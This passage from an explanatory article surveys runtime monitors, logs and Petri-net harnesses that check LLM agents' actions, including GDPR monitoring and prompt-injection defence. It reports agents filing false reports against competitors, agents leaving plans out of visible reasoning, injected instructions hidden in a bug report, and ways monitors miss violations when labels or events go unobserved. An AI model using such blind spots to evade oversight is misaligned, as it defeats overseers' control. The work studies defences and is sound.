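- The *runtime verifier*, a much smaller model called Qwen3-0.6B, checks reports during the simulation. It sees the actions and the reason for the report but not the accused agent's reasoning, because a real platform can read a post but usually not the thoughts that preceded it.

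To test the post-hoc judge, Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a more expensive one, which used the model gpt-5.4 and detailed instructions.

| Setting | Agents | Flagged agents that the expensive judge also flagged (precision) | Violators found (recall) | Compliant agents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 896 | 93.8% | 75.7% | 3% |
| Chatbots | 887 | 88.0% | 79.9% | 18% |
| Fishing | 480 | 96.9% | 75.8% | 6% |

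The last column is calculated from their counts, treating the expensive judge as correct. The cheaper judge misses a fifth to a quarter of the violators. Ye and Steinhardt therefore call their violation rates conservative, which is fair for the totals, but the cheaper judge also flagged 60 chatbot agents that the expensive judge cleared. The rates in the table measure disagreement between two language models, so only human labels could reveal a kind of deception that both overlook.

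The evidence on the runtime verifier is indirect. In 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of misbehaving agent, removing only the agents with violations confirmed by the verifier separated violators from compliant agents better than removing every reported agent. In the twelfth, the two methods tied to two decimal places.

Access to the reasoning changes what counts as a violation. Under the expensive judge's instructions for the social-media setting, an agent that decides to lie in an advertisement has violated the norm even if the lie is not visible in the final text. A judge that sees only actions has to let that agent pass. But Ye and Steinhardt note that agents need not write down why they act, so a company that relies on the reasoning should expect to miss agents that leave their plans out of it.

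Replay has the advantage that the same log always gives the same result, and anyone can check that result with pencil and paper. A company could use a language model to turn messages into events and then replay the events, but errors in the translation would carry over into the replay.

### Who writes the record

Some of Ye and Steinhardt's agents, which had learned from bad medical advice and insecure code, filed false reports in the social-media and chatbot settings to get rid of competitors. When every report led to removal, compliant agents disappeared from those settings almost as fast as violators. Any check that relies on reports from interested parties has this weakness, including one that relies on a log the agent writes itself.

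Modgil, Oren and colleagues, in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, use a purchase to illustrate the problem. A finance department must pay a supplier within seven days. If a message saying "we have paid" counts as compliance, the department can send it without paying. Relying on the supplier's confirmation instead would let the supplier stay silent and have the department punished for a payment it made. Modgil and colleagues conclude that the parties must agree beforehand on what counts as compliance and whom they trust to observe it. In this case, the observer could be the bank.

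For the deployment agent, the review system should therefore write the *approve* entry, and the production server should write the *execute* entry. If the agent writes both, a fitness of 1 shows only that the agent can write a compliant log.

A log can have gaps even if nobody has tampered with it. A missing token in Approved may mean that nobody approved the release or that the review system failed to record an approval. A deployment through a side channel leaves no event to replay. The company can look for gaps by comparing the log with independent records, such as by checking whether each version that ran on the server has an *execute* entry.

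Someone may also alter the log later. A common protection is to store with each entry a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry changes its hash and all later ones. If the company regularly deposits the latest hash with an outsider, any rewriting of earlier entries will produce a mismatch with the deposited hash. This doesn't prevent tampering, only reveals it, and it can't detect entries that were false from the start.

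Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight recorder in aircraft, to store sensor data and the control processes that acted on them. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built such a recorder into the layer of a robot's control system that handles ethical reasoning. They note that companies have let only their own experts see the data from similar devices in cars, and argue that the recorder is of real value only if outsiders have access.

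They also consider sensor and control data insufficient, because an investigator needs to see how the robot used its data to reach its decision. Their robot makes ethical decisions with explicit logical rules, so the recorder can log each step. They call it virtually impossible to extract such explanations from neural networks. A recorder on a learned agent can therefore support a replay of what the agent did, but it will not show why the agent did it.

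Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). An agent that deploys ordinary software would probably not count as high-risk. Article 12 states what the logs must help people do, such as identify risks, but for most high-risk systems it does not list the events to record. A log could therefore satisfy the Act but lack the approvals that a replay would need.

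Providers and users of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Post-hoc checking finds violations only when someone runs it, so a company that keeps its logs for six months and replays them once a year will delete half of them before checking them.

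## A data-protection monitor for language-model agents

Someone must decide which events a log contains before it can be replayed. That is hard when an agent talks to customers, because a customer can reveal an address or ask for data to be deleted in any words. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that turns the conversation into events while the agent runs. It checks compliance with four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and blocks tool calls and messages that break them.

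Arfelt, Basin and Debois had already checked an ordinary log against GDPR rules in *Monitoring the GDPR* (2019). They translated several of the regulation's articles into temporal logic and applied them to 12,151 log entries from a foundation that awards grants. They found 17 violations, including eight withdrawn applications that the foundation never deleted, though the log predates the GDPR, so the foundation did not yet have to comply. Each type of entry in that log had a fixed meaning. "Application received" implied consent because nobody could submit the form without ticking a box. Messages between a chatbot and its customers have no such fixed meanings, and Kahani and colleagues describe the translation of messages into events as their main contribution.

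### From a conversation to a trace

C-Trace records a run as a trace *e*<sub>1</sub> *e*<sub>2</sub> … *e*<sub>n</sub>. Each event is a user message, an assistant message, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or an erasure request. C-Trace attaches two labels to each event *e*:

- *C*(*e*) is the set of categories of personal data in the event, such as email address or date of birth. A program called the extractor finds them by matching patterns in the text.
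- Π(*e*) is the set of purposes the event serves, such as support or marketing. They come from a table that assigns a purpose to each tool, plus any purpose that the request itself names.

The company also writes a policy that declares its purposes and lists the data necessary for each. As their running example, Kahani and colleagues use a shop agent they adapted from an OpenAI sample program.

| Purpose | Necessary data | Tools |
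|---|---|---|
| Support | email, order number | look up customer, refund item, notify customer |
| Sales | email, order number | order item |
| Marketing | email | send marketing email |

### The four predicates

Write *D* for the declared purposes, *N*(π) for the data necessary for purpose π, and *L* for the purposes that the company may pursue without consent because it has a legitimate interest in them, such as support. The predicates are then:

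- **Consent.** If *e*<sub>i</sub> carries personal data, then for every π in Π(*e*<sub>i</sub>), either π is in *L* or some earlier event *e*<sub>j</sub> (*j* < *i*) records consent to π.
- **Purpose limitation.** Π(*e*<sub>i</sub>) ⊆ *D*: every purpose of an event is a declared one.
- **Data minimisation.** If *e*<sub>i</sub> is a tool call, then *C*(*e*<sub>i</sub>) ⊆ ⋃ *N*(π), where the union runs over all π in Π(*e*<sub>i</sub>). Each category of data in the call must be necessary for at least one of its purposes.
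- **Erasure.** If *e*<sub>i</sub> is an erasure request for person *s*, no later event *e*<sub>j</sub> (*j* > *i*) discloses *s*.

All four are safety properties, since no later event can repair a violation. C-Trace can therefore check each event as it arrives and then forward it, block it, or remove the unnecessary data and check it again.

The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is "necessary" for the purpose. Arfelt and colleagues had earlier tried to express this as "whatever the company collects, it eventually uses". That is too strict, because an airline collects emergency contacts that it hopes never to use. It also can't be monitored, because "eventually" sets no deadline. C-Trace avoids both problems by having the company list the necessary data in advance, but this means a person has to interpret a vague legal term. If the company lists date of birth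 as necessary for support, C-Trace will let the agent collect it from everyone.

### A customer who only claims to have consented

Suppose a customer asks the shop agent for a refund. The agent looks up the order and makes the refund, which takes seven events, none of them a consent. The customer then writes that they consented to marketing yesterday and asks the agent to sign them up using their email address.

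1. C-Trace records this as event 8, a user message. Only the application's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in box, can create a consent event, so the claim has no effect on the predicates.
2. The agent takes the customer's word for it and tries to call the marketing tool. This is event 9, with *C*(*e*<sub>9</sub>) = {email} and Π(*e*<sub>9</sub>) = {marketing}.
3. Marketing is not in *L*, and no event from 1 to 8 records consent to it, so event 9 violates the consent predicate.
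4. C-Trace blocks the call before the email goes out and adds the predicate, event number, data category and decision to an audit log.

If the customer is telling the truth, the shop has to copy yesterday's consent into today's trace, or C-Trace will block an email that the law allows.

The consent predicate, as printed, has two gaps. It accepts any earlier consent to the same purpose, even if the customer has since withdrawn it. It also does not check who gave the consent, which matters if one trace covers several customers. In earlier work, Arfelt and colleagues required that the person has not revoked consent since giving it. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024), also earlier, requires that the consent come from the user whose data the application uses.

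The erasure predicate stops the agent from mentioning the customer again, but it does not check that anyone deleted the data. Arfelt and colleagues have a separate formula for deletion, with a 30-day deadline. The predicate can also be too strict. If the customer returns in the same session to buy something, it blocks a confirmation that contains their email address. Kahani and colleagues note that a company can add exceptions.

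### Results on four agents

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on the shop agent, an airline's customer-service agent, a medical-records assistant and an agent that checks new bank customers. All four ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and carried out requests without refusing, so that the results would measure the monitor rather than the model's tendency to refuse.

Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each predicate. A program generated half of them from a few sample requests. The other half combined prompts from public collections of adversarial texts with a request to use a particular tool.

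The researchers compared C-Trace with two filters that examine each event by itself. One blocks tool calls containing certain sensitive categories of data, and the other is Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data. The table sums the results across all four agents.

| Attack (400 dialogues each) | Succeeded without a monitor | With the keyword filter | With Presidio | With C-Trace |
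|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of consent | 318 | 313 | 311 | 0 |
| Use for an undeclared purpose | 239 | 197 | 220 | 0 |
| Collecting unnecessary data | 306 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Disclosure after an erasure request | 170 | 163 | 163 | 0 |

The filters helped a lot only against the collection of unnecessary data, because they can recognise a government ID number in a tool call without any context. Whether a marketing email is allowed depends on earlier events in the conversation, which the filters don't record. The keyword filter also blocked 98% of ordinary dialogues at the bank, where customers have to identify themselves. Presidio blocked at most 2% of compliant dialogues for any agent, and C-Trace blocked none.

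This is good evidence that such a monitor needs the history. It doesn't show that C-Trace is better than other monitors that keep a history, since Kahani and colleagues did not test any.

They also switched off one predicate at a time. Without the consent predicate, all 100 false claims succeeded at the shop and the bank. Without the purpose-limitation predicate, at most 19% of the corresponding attacks succeeded for any agent, because data used for an undeclared purpose usually lacks consent too.

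### Why the 0% holds by construction

A separate test program decides whether a false claim of consent succeeded by checking whether the events that C-Trace accepted include a marketing call without earlier consent to marketing. But C-Trace blocks exactly those calls. The test program doesn't use the predicates' code, but it checks the same condition on the same labels, so it could find a violation only if C-Trace had a bug. Kahani and colleagues themselves write that the 0% holds "by construction" when the extractor makes no mistakes.

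The result therefore shows that the program implements its predicates correctly. As further evidence, the researchers wrote the same policy in two other languages, and the three versions agreed on every trace compared (400 in one comparison and 720 in the other). However, the versions would also agree if they all misread the law in the same way.

Another experiment says more about the legal reading. The researchers gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles, without the predicates, and showed it 251 dialogues that the test program had classed as violations. It agreed in 88% of cases:

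| Principle | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Erasure | 100% |
| Data minimisation | 99% |
| Purpose limitation | 91% |
| Consent | 71% |

The test program had classed all these dialogues as violations, so wherever the judge disagreed, it had found no violation. For consent, the policy was stricter than the judge in 29% of cases. Kahani and colleagues attribute this to a real ambiguity about when a message sent through a support channel requires consent. This is plausible, since a refund notice that mentions a discount could count as service or as advertising. But the judge was also gpt-4o-mini, and it may have misread the article.

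According to Hublet and colleagues, a program can check whether a formula is enforceable, but only legal experts can assess whether it is an acceptable interpretation of the law. They found several inaccuracies in an earlier collection of over 900 formulas meant to cover most of the GDPR, although their own preliminary study did not involve legal experts either.

### When the extractor makes mistakes

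The zeros in the table depend on the extractor finding every piece of personal data. To test what happens when it misses some, Kahani and colleagues deleted each category label from the monitor's input with a fixed probability and counted how many violations got through. In a separate test, they added wrong labels to compliant dialogues and counted how many of these C-Trace blocked. The ranges below cover the four agents.

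| Noise | False claim of consent | Unnecessary data | Disclosure after erasure | Compliant dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–10% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

At 10% noise, C-Trace allowed at most 12% of violations and blocked at most 16% of compliant dialogues. With half the labels missing, it allowed up to 60% of the disclosures attempted after an erasure request.

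Missing data labels weaken the consent predicate because it applies only to events that carry personal data. If the extractor misses the email address in a marketing call, C-Trace treats the call as containing no personal data and lets it pass. When an email address is the only personal data in the call, the share of missed violations should be about equal to the noise rate, which is roughly what happened.

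The percentages for violations are shares of the attacks that would have succeeded without a monitor. For the medical agent, 12% of the disclosures after erasure is only about five out of 100 attack dialogues. Kahani and colleagues say that C-Trace stays below the baselines at this noise level, but that isn't true of unnecessary data, where the keyword filter let nothing through. (The filter had the advantage of labels without noise.)

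A real extractor would fail on particular kinds of input rather than at random. If it recognises only dates written in digits, it misses every date of birth that a customer writes in words, and an attacker who notices this can exploit it every time.

The purpose labels had no noise, so attacks using an undeclared purpose stayed at 0% even at the highest noise level. But these labels can be wrong too. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) states that checking purposes requires a precise definition of "purpose" and a way to compare the intended purpose with what the program does. In the shop's policy, notifying a customer counts as support. If the agent adds an unrequested advertisement to a refund notice, the label is still "support" and all four predicates are satisfied.

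### When an exact monitor exists

Better predicates cannot make up for a missing label. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) states the exact condition under which a monitor can always give the right answer, and presents AgenticRV, a system for connecting different kinds of monitors to the same agent.

Let *H* be the set of histories that could occur. For a history τ in *H*, let *obs*(τ) be what the monitor receives and *b*(τ) the right answer, such as "allow" or "block". A monitor that is right for every history exists if and only if

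for all τ and τ′ in *H*: if *obs*(τ) = *obs*(τ′), then *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′).

In words, histories that give the monitor the same observations must require the same answer. This condition is necessary because a monitor that relies only on its observations gives all such histories the same answer, which cannot be right for all of them if they require different ones. The condition is also sufficient, because the monitor can respond to each sequence of observations with the one answer required by every history that produces it.

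Now suppose the shop agent looks up a customer in two dialogues. In one, the call contains an email address and an order number. In the other, it also contains a date of birth that the extractor misses. C-Trace receives {email, order number} both times, although it should allow one call and block the other. No monitor that relies on these labels can decide both calls correctly, whatever its rules.

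C-Trace could block both calls, but that would refuse a legitimate request. Kahani and colleagues recommend blocking when a category is ambiguous. This helps when the extractor flags uncertainty, but not when it misses the date entirely.

Ferrando tested a similar loss of information with an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may send a report about an incident only if someone has approved that incident. Six of the eight reporting requests were unsafe. With full information, the monitors blocked all six and allowed the two safe ones. When Ferrando removed the labels that said which incident an event belonged to, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. C-Trace's consent predicate, as printed, has the same weakness because it doesn't check whose consent it finds. When the temporal monitor received only events from the reporting tool, it had no record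 of the approvals and blocked both safe requests.

Leaving out events can also make the monitor miscount steps. If a rule requires an approval within the last six steps and the monitor doesn't receive some of the steps since the approval, an old approval can look recent.

### Attempted and completed actions

If a monitor blocks an action, the agent has attempted it but not completed it. Suppose a company's monitor checks that a deployment agent never *requests* an unapproved deployment, and blocks all deployments once the verdict is "violated". A single unapproved request makes that verdict permanent, even though the release never went live. The monitor will then block every later deployment, including approved ones.

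Ferrando solves this by checking whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened so far. A separate audit can record the failed attempt. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would be dangerous because it could also erase approvals and withdrawals that still matter.

C-Trace makes a similar distinction. It removes blocked events from the trace it uses for later decisions but keeps them in an audit trace. The customer can therefore still get help with an order after the marketing email is blocked, and a reviewer can see what the agent tried to do. C-Trace's record of erasure is less reliable, because it logs the erasure event when the customer asks for deletion. If the database then fails to delete the data, the event looks the same as if the deletion had succeeded.

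Ferrando also proves that blocking keeps all completed actions within a safety rule under four conditions:

- every relevant action passes through the check (complete mediation);
- checks and actions happen one at a time;
- the monitor rejects every request that would break the rule;
- a rejection, or a failure of the check, really prevents the action.

The proof is by induction. Before the agent has acted, no rule has been broken. A blocked request changes nothing, and an allowed one keeps the completed actions within the rule. The actions must happen one at a time because, if the deployment agent requested two releases at once with a single approval, both checks might run before the approval was marked as used, and both releases would go through.

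The main experiment used two monitors for the incident-response agent. A temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair. It also blocked reports labeled "secret" but did not receive their text. The report monitor checked the text and destination of each report but had no information about approvals or backups. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences, without a language model, under four conditions.

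| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor missed one repair without approval and one with an outdated approval. Ferrando chose the requests to show that the monitors complement each other, so the numbers don't indicate how safe a real agent would be. But the mislabelled report suggests that C-Trace could benefit from a second extractor that works differently, because it could catch some of the data that the first one misses.

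### Rules that users write themselves

C-Trace comes with four predicates for one law, whereas *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language in which users write their own rules for language-model agents. A rule specifies an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. Asking the user would also be useful in the shop dialogue, since the customer could give valid consent immediately.

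Wang and colleagues report that handwritten rules prevented all hazardous actions by a simulated household robot, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 59% to 54%. The rules also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios. For an agent that writes and runs code, the researchers report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe cases. Their detailed counts show that the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share is 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and let those run.

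The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so these results show mainly that the rules stop the dangers they were written for. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well, catching 87% of the risky code and preventing violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were much too broad. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant.

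*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) goes further and has the agent's own model derive the rules from its instructions. This saves the user work, but the rules can vary from one attempt to the next. AgentSpec also depends on correct observations. For example, it can misapply a rule about family members if the list of family members is wrong or incomplete.

### Duties that no session trace contains

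Even a perfect extractor would leave much of the GDPR unchecked. Kahani and colleagues exclude impact assessments, breach notifications and records of processing, and Arfelt and colleagues list many other duties that a log of system actions cannot settle. A trace of one conversation cannot show whether the company

- has adequate security and assessed the risks before starting high-risk processing;
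- has appointed a data protection officer if it needs one;
- explained the processing clearly before the customer ticked the consent box;
- deleted the data from other systems and told the companies it had shared the data with to delete it too;
- deletes data from old conversations once it no longer needs them;
- meets the conditions for sending personal data outside the EU, for instance to the provider of the language model.

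Some of these leave records elsewhere, so a company-wide monitor could check, for instance, whether a deletion happened on time. Others require a person to read and judge documents.

The company must also report personal data breaches likely to put people's rights at risk, currently within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, according to ISW Legal's *The Regulation*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU agreed in October 2026 on a proposal to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports only when the risk is high. The proposal is not yet law, and negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The company has to notice a breach before it can report it, but if the extractor overlooks an address that the agent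 reveals to the wrong person, C-Trace's audit log lists the message as compliant.

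## A Petri net that admits or refuses an agent's actions

C-Trace and Ferrando's monitors block an action that would immediately break a rule. But an action that breaks no rule when it happens can still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a deployment agent starts an approved rollout, and a few minutes later an incident makes the company freeze all releases. If the rollout then completes by itself, software goes live during the freeze, and blocking the agent's next action won't prevent it. The Pac-Man supervisor had the same weakness, since it let the agent walk into corridors where every move broke a norm.

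Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, an October preprint, propose placing a Petri net with lookahead between a language model and its tools. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a bug report that ends with "deploy immediately". The net tracks what has happened so far and determines whether the proposed action may happen now, without trying to recognise hidden instructions.

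Other systems also check actions against an agent's history. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses temporal logic contracts to allow or block proposed actions and to evaluate recorded runs. Gu and Zhu go further by computing which actions are safe whatever happens afterwards.

### Four checks on each proposed call

The software around a language model, often called its harness, carries out the tool calls that the model proposes. Gu and Zhu's harness contains an *agentic execution Petri net*, a coloured Petri net in which each transition is labelled with the action it stands for, who is responsible for it (an agent, a human or the environment) and whether the harness can refuse it. The marking records, for example, how many approvals are unused and how much of a budget is left.

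The harness carries out a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

1. An interface matches the call to a transition *t* that belongs to this agent and that the harness can refuse.
2. A validator accepts the call's arguments, for example because the recipient is on a list of allowed addresses.
3. *t* is enabled in the current marking *M*, so all the tokens it needs are there.
4. A supervisor, which is a table computed in advance, permits *t* at *M*.

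If the agent proposes a deployment that nobody has approved, the call fails the third check because the place for approvals is empty. The wording of the proposal makes no difference. The agent can't supply the approval itself, because only a human can perform *approve*.

The fourth check matters because the net, like the Norm Nets discussed earlier, contains transitions that break norms, such as publishing a release during a freeze. That transition can pass the third check because all the tokens it needs may be present, so the supervisor has to refuse it.

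A refusal leaves the marking unchanged. The model receives an error message and may try again.

### Approvals that run out

Suppose that *approve* puts one token in the place *Approved*, that *execute* removes one, and that no other transition touches this place. The number of tokens in it is then always

unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals granted − executions.

A place cannot hold fewer than zero tokens, so the number of executions cannot exceed the initial approvals plus those granted since. This proof uses only the net's arrows and requires no search through its markings.

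With no initial approvals, two approvals and three attempted executions, the net runs as follows.

| Event | Result | Unspent approvals |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 |
| *approve* | fires | 1 |
| *approve* | fires | 2 |
| *execute* | fires | 1 |
| *execute* | fires | 0 |
| *execute* | refused | 0 |

A designer can also let a transition test for a token without using it up, by drawing an arrow from the transition back to the token's place. This suits a lasting condition such as "there is no freeze". It would be a mistake for approvals, because a single approval would then authorise any number of executions. The formula **G**(*deploy* → *approved*) has the same problem if *approved* is a flag that stays on after the first deployment.

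Colours tie an approval to one release. The token carries a hash of the software the reviewer approved, and *execute* accepts the token only if the hash matches the software the agent is about to deploy. This would prevent the error in Ferrando's experiment, where an approval for one incident let through a report about another.

*Approved* is an example of a monitor place, a place that enforces a limit on how often transitions fire. Let *y*(*t*) be the number of times that transition *t* has fired. To enforce

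Σ η(*t*) · *y*(*t*) ≤ β,

where the η(*t*) are whole numbers and β is a whole number of at least zero, the designer adds a place with β tokens. Each firing of *t* removes η(*t*) tokens if η(*t*) is positive and adds −η(*t*) if it is negative. The place then always holds β minus the sum, and since it can't go below zero, the sum can't exceed β. For approvals, η is 1 for *execute* and −1 for *approve*. For a budget of 100 tool calls, η is 1 for each call and β is 100. This works only if the harness can refuse the transitions that use up the tokens. It also doesn't ensure that the agent can finish, because the budget may run out halfway.

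A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, cannot enforce the approval rule for every possible number of approvals. Suppose one with *k* states could. There are *k* + 1 approval counts from 0 to *k*, so two of them, *m* < *n*, must lead to the same state. The automaton has to allow *n* executions after *n* approvals, so it also allows *n* executions after only *m* approvals, which breaks the rule.

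LTL has the same limitation, because a finite automaton can check any LTL formula. In practice the difference is small. If a company never has more than 50 unspent approvals, an automaton with 52 states is enough: one for each count from 0 to 50 and one for a violation. With a monitor place, nobody has to choose the limit beforehand.

The harness's record of used approvals must also survive a crash. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, gave agents from three model families high-risk tasks such as payments and left it unclear whether the action had succeeded. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was highest, at 58%, when the confirmation of success was lost. A system that issues single-use codes and records only which codes have been used will issue a new code for the repeated request, so the agent may pay twice on one authorisation.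 Two designs that kept a lasting record of each authorisation prevented this in every test. The receiving service must also detect repeated requests to avoid duplicate payments.

### Outcomes that the harness cannot refuse

Gu and Zhu call a transition *controllable* if the harness can refuse it. The agent's tool calls and messages are controllable, while tool results, human decisions and incidents are *uncontrollable*. The supervisor therefore has to keep the net out of every marking from which uncontrollable transitions alone could lead to a forbidden marking.

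The method comes from supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) lists the theory's three objectives: the supervised system meets all the requirements in the model, the supervisor restricts only controllable events, and the system can always reach a designated final state.

In a small example of how to compute such a supervisor, an agent has to update a customer database. The net has seven places and one token.

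| Token in | Controllable transitions | Uncontrollable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | *edit directly* → Editing; *copy* → Copied; *ask administrator* → Requested | |
| Editing | | *finish* → Done; *crash* → Lost |
| Copied | *update and swap* → Done | |
| Requested | | *update* → Done; *lock* → Locked |
| Locked | *force the lock* → Lost | |
| Done (task finished) | | |
| Lost (forbidden) | | |

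With one token, each place corresponds to one marking. The computation starts with all seven markings and removes those the agent must not reach.

1. Remove Lost, because it is forbidden.
2. Remove Editing, because an uncontrollable crash would lead to Lost. Ready stays, since the supervisor can refuse *edit directly*, and Locked stays, since it can refuse *force the lock*.
3. Remove Locked. It is safe if the supervisor refuses *force the lock*, but the agent can then never finish.
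4. Remove Requested, because the administrator may lock the database, and the supervisor cannot prevent this.

Ready, Copied and Done remain. No uncontrollable transition leads out of this set, and the agent can finish from each of the three, so another pass would remove nothing. The computation has reached a *fixed point*. The supervisor permits *copy* and *update and swap*, but refuses *edit directly* and *ask administrator*.

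Gu and Zhu adapt a classical result to show that the initial marking remains after this procedure if and only if there is a safe supervisor under which the agent can always finish. In that case, the computed supervisor is *maximally permissive*, meaning that at every marking another such supervisor reaches, it permits every action the other would permit.

The agent is forbidden to ask an administrator because the model contains no way to unlock the database safely. If the company adds an uncontrollable transition *unlock* from Locked to Ready, the computation keeps both Locked and Requested, and the agent may ask. The computation searches every reachable marking before the agent runs, so it is practical only for fairly small nets. While the agent runs, the harness only looks up the result.

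The supervisor keeps it possible for the agent to finish the task but can't make it do so. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate that decides before each irreversible action and never interferes with a compliant run can enforce only safety properties. It therefore can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which is not a safety property. The confirmation may never come if the gate allows the payment, but blocking the payment would interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

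*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) partly gets around this by not letting the agent end its task while a duty is open. This turns the duty into the safety property "do not stop before you have done this". MENTOR uses a language model to translate a company's written manual into temporal logic, then computes which tool calls are unsafe by treating tool results as an opponent's moves in a game. The agent can still run out of calls with a duty open, and on one benchmark MENTOR allowed it to stop after 25 calls even if a duty was still open.

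### From the net to the running system

A safe supervisor keeps the net out of forbidden markings, but the company wants to keep its real servers and data out of unsafe states. Gu and Zhu prove the following theorem:

If the supervisor is safe on the net and four assumptions hold, every state that the running system reaches is safe.

A state counts as safe if the system has executed no unauthorised action.

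| Assumption | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | The initial marking correctly describes the system at the start. | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave. |
| Step simulation | After every step, the marking still describes the system correctly. | The interface matches a call to the wrong transition, so the harness checks one action and carries out another. |
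| Safety reflection | Whenever the marking is not forbidden, the real state is safe. | The designers overlooked a kind of harm, and no forbidden marking represents it. |
| Complete mediation | Every consequential action passes the four checks, and the harness registers every relevant outside event. | The agent acts through another channel, or a freeze begins and the harness does not know. |

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Initial correspondence means that the marking describes the system at the start. Complete mediation means that each step is an admitted action, a registered event or something internal to the agent, such as drafting text. Step simulation ensures that the marking still describes the system after each step. Since the supervisor is safe, this marking is not forbidden, and safety reflection then implies that the real state is safe.

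The theorem holds however the language model chooses its proposals, even if an attacker controls the model completely and its parameters are unreadable. It covers every possible sequence of proposals, including ones nobody has observed. This is formal verification in the strict sense, but it verifies what the harness lets through, not the agent's own choices.

The assumptions have to be true, however, and technology can enforce only some of them. Complete mediation, a computer security principle that Xu and colleagues trace to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, requires a system to check authorisation every time someone accesses a protected object. A company can enforce this for the agent's own actions by confining the agent to a sandbox and keeping all passwords with a trusted program, the credential broker. The agent then has no other way to reach the servers.

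A sandbox can't ensure that the harness registers outside events. The results of admitted calls come back through the harness, and a company can arrange for human approvals to take effect only through it, but some other system has to report an incident. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness could check that system for a freeze before it admits a release. If the harness observes an event that doesn't fit the current marking, it stops admitting actions and calls a human, but it can't do this for events it doesn't observe.

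Initial correspondence and safety reflection depend on people writing the net correctly. Step simulation depends on the software, and Gu and Zhu call the interface the part most prone to error. As in Ferrando's proof, the harness must also process calls and events one at a time. An admitted action and its transition in the net must take effect together, with no outside event in between, which is hard to achieve across a network. Xu and colleagues note that a ledger and an outside tool generally can't share one indivisible transaction. Their system records that it has admitted an action, then calls the tool and repeats the call with the same identifier if no answer arrives. This handles lost answers, but a freeze could still begin between the check and the publication.

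### Why a safe release needs a second step

Gu and Zhu apply the method to a release agent that plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, requests a human review and starts the rollout. The net has 20 places and 18 transitions. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and a marking is forbidden if a release went live during a freeze. They computed the maximally permissive supervisor for five versions of the process.

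| Version of the release process | Reachable markings | Reachable under the supervisor | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rollout whose completion the supervisor can stop | 27 | 20 | no |
| The same, and the harness can abort a rollout caught by a freeze | 28 | 20 | no |
| The same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | yes |
| The same, but the supervisor cannot stop the completion | 30 | 20 | no |
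| Two-step rollout with a separate *publish* | 32 | 30 | yes |

If freezes never end, an agent that holds an approval when a freeze begins can never use it and can't finish. The supervisor avoids this by refusing the approval itself, so nothing goes live.

Once freezes can end, the agent can deploy, but only because this version lets the supervisor stop a rollout that has already started. In reality, the deployment servers complete the rollout by themselves. When Gu and Zhu made completion uncontrollable, any started rollout could reach a forbidden marking if an incident occurred and the rollout then completed, so every safe supervisor must refuse to let a rollout start, just as the database supervisor had to refuse *edit directly*.

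They solve this by splitting the rollout into two steps. The servers first prepare the release without making it available, and the agent then has to request *publish*, which the supervisor can still refuse. If a freeze begins between these steps, the release waits until the freeze ends or the agent aborts the rollout.

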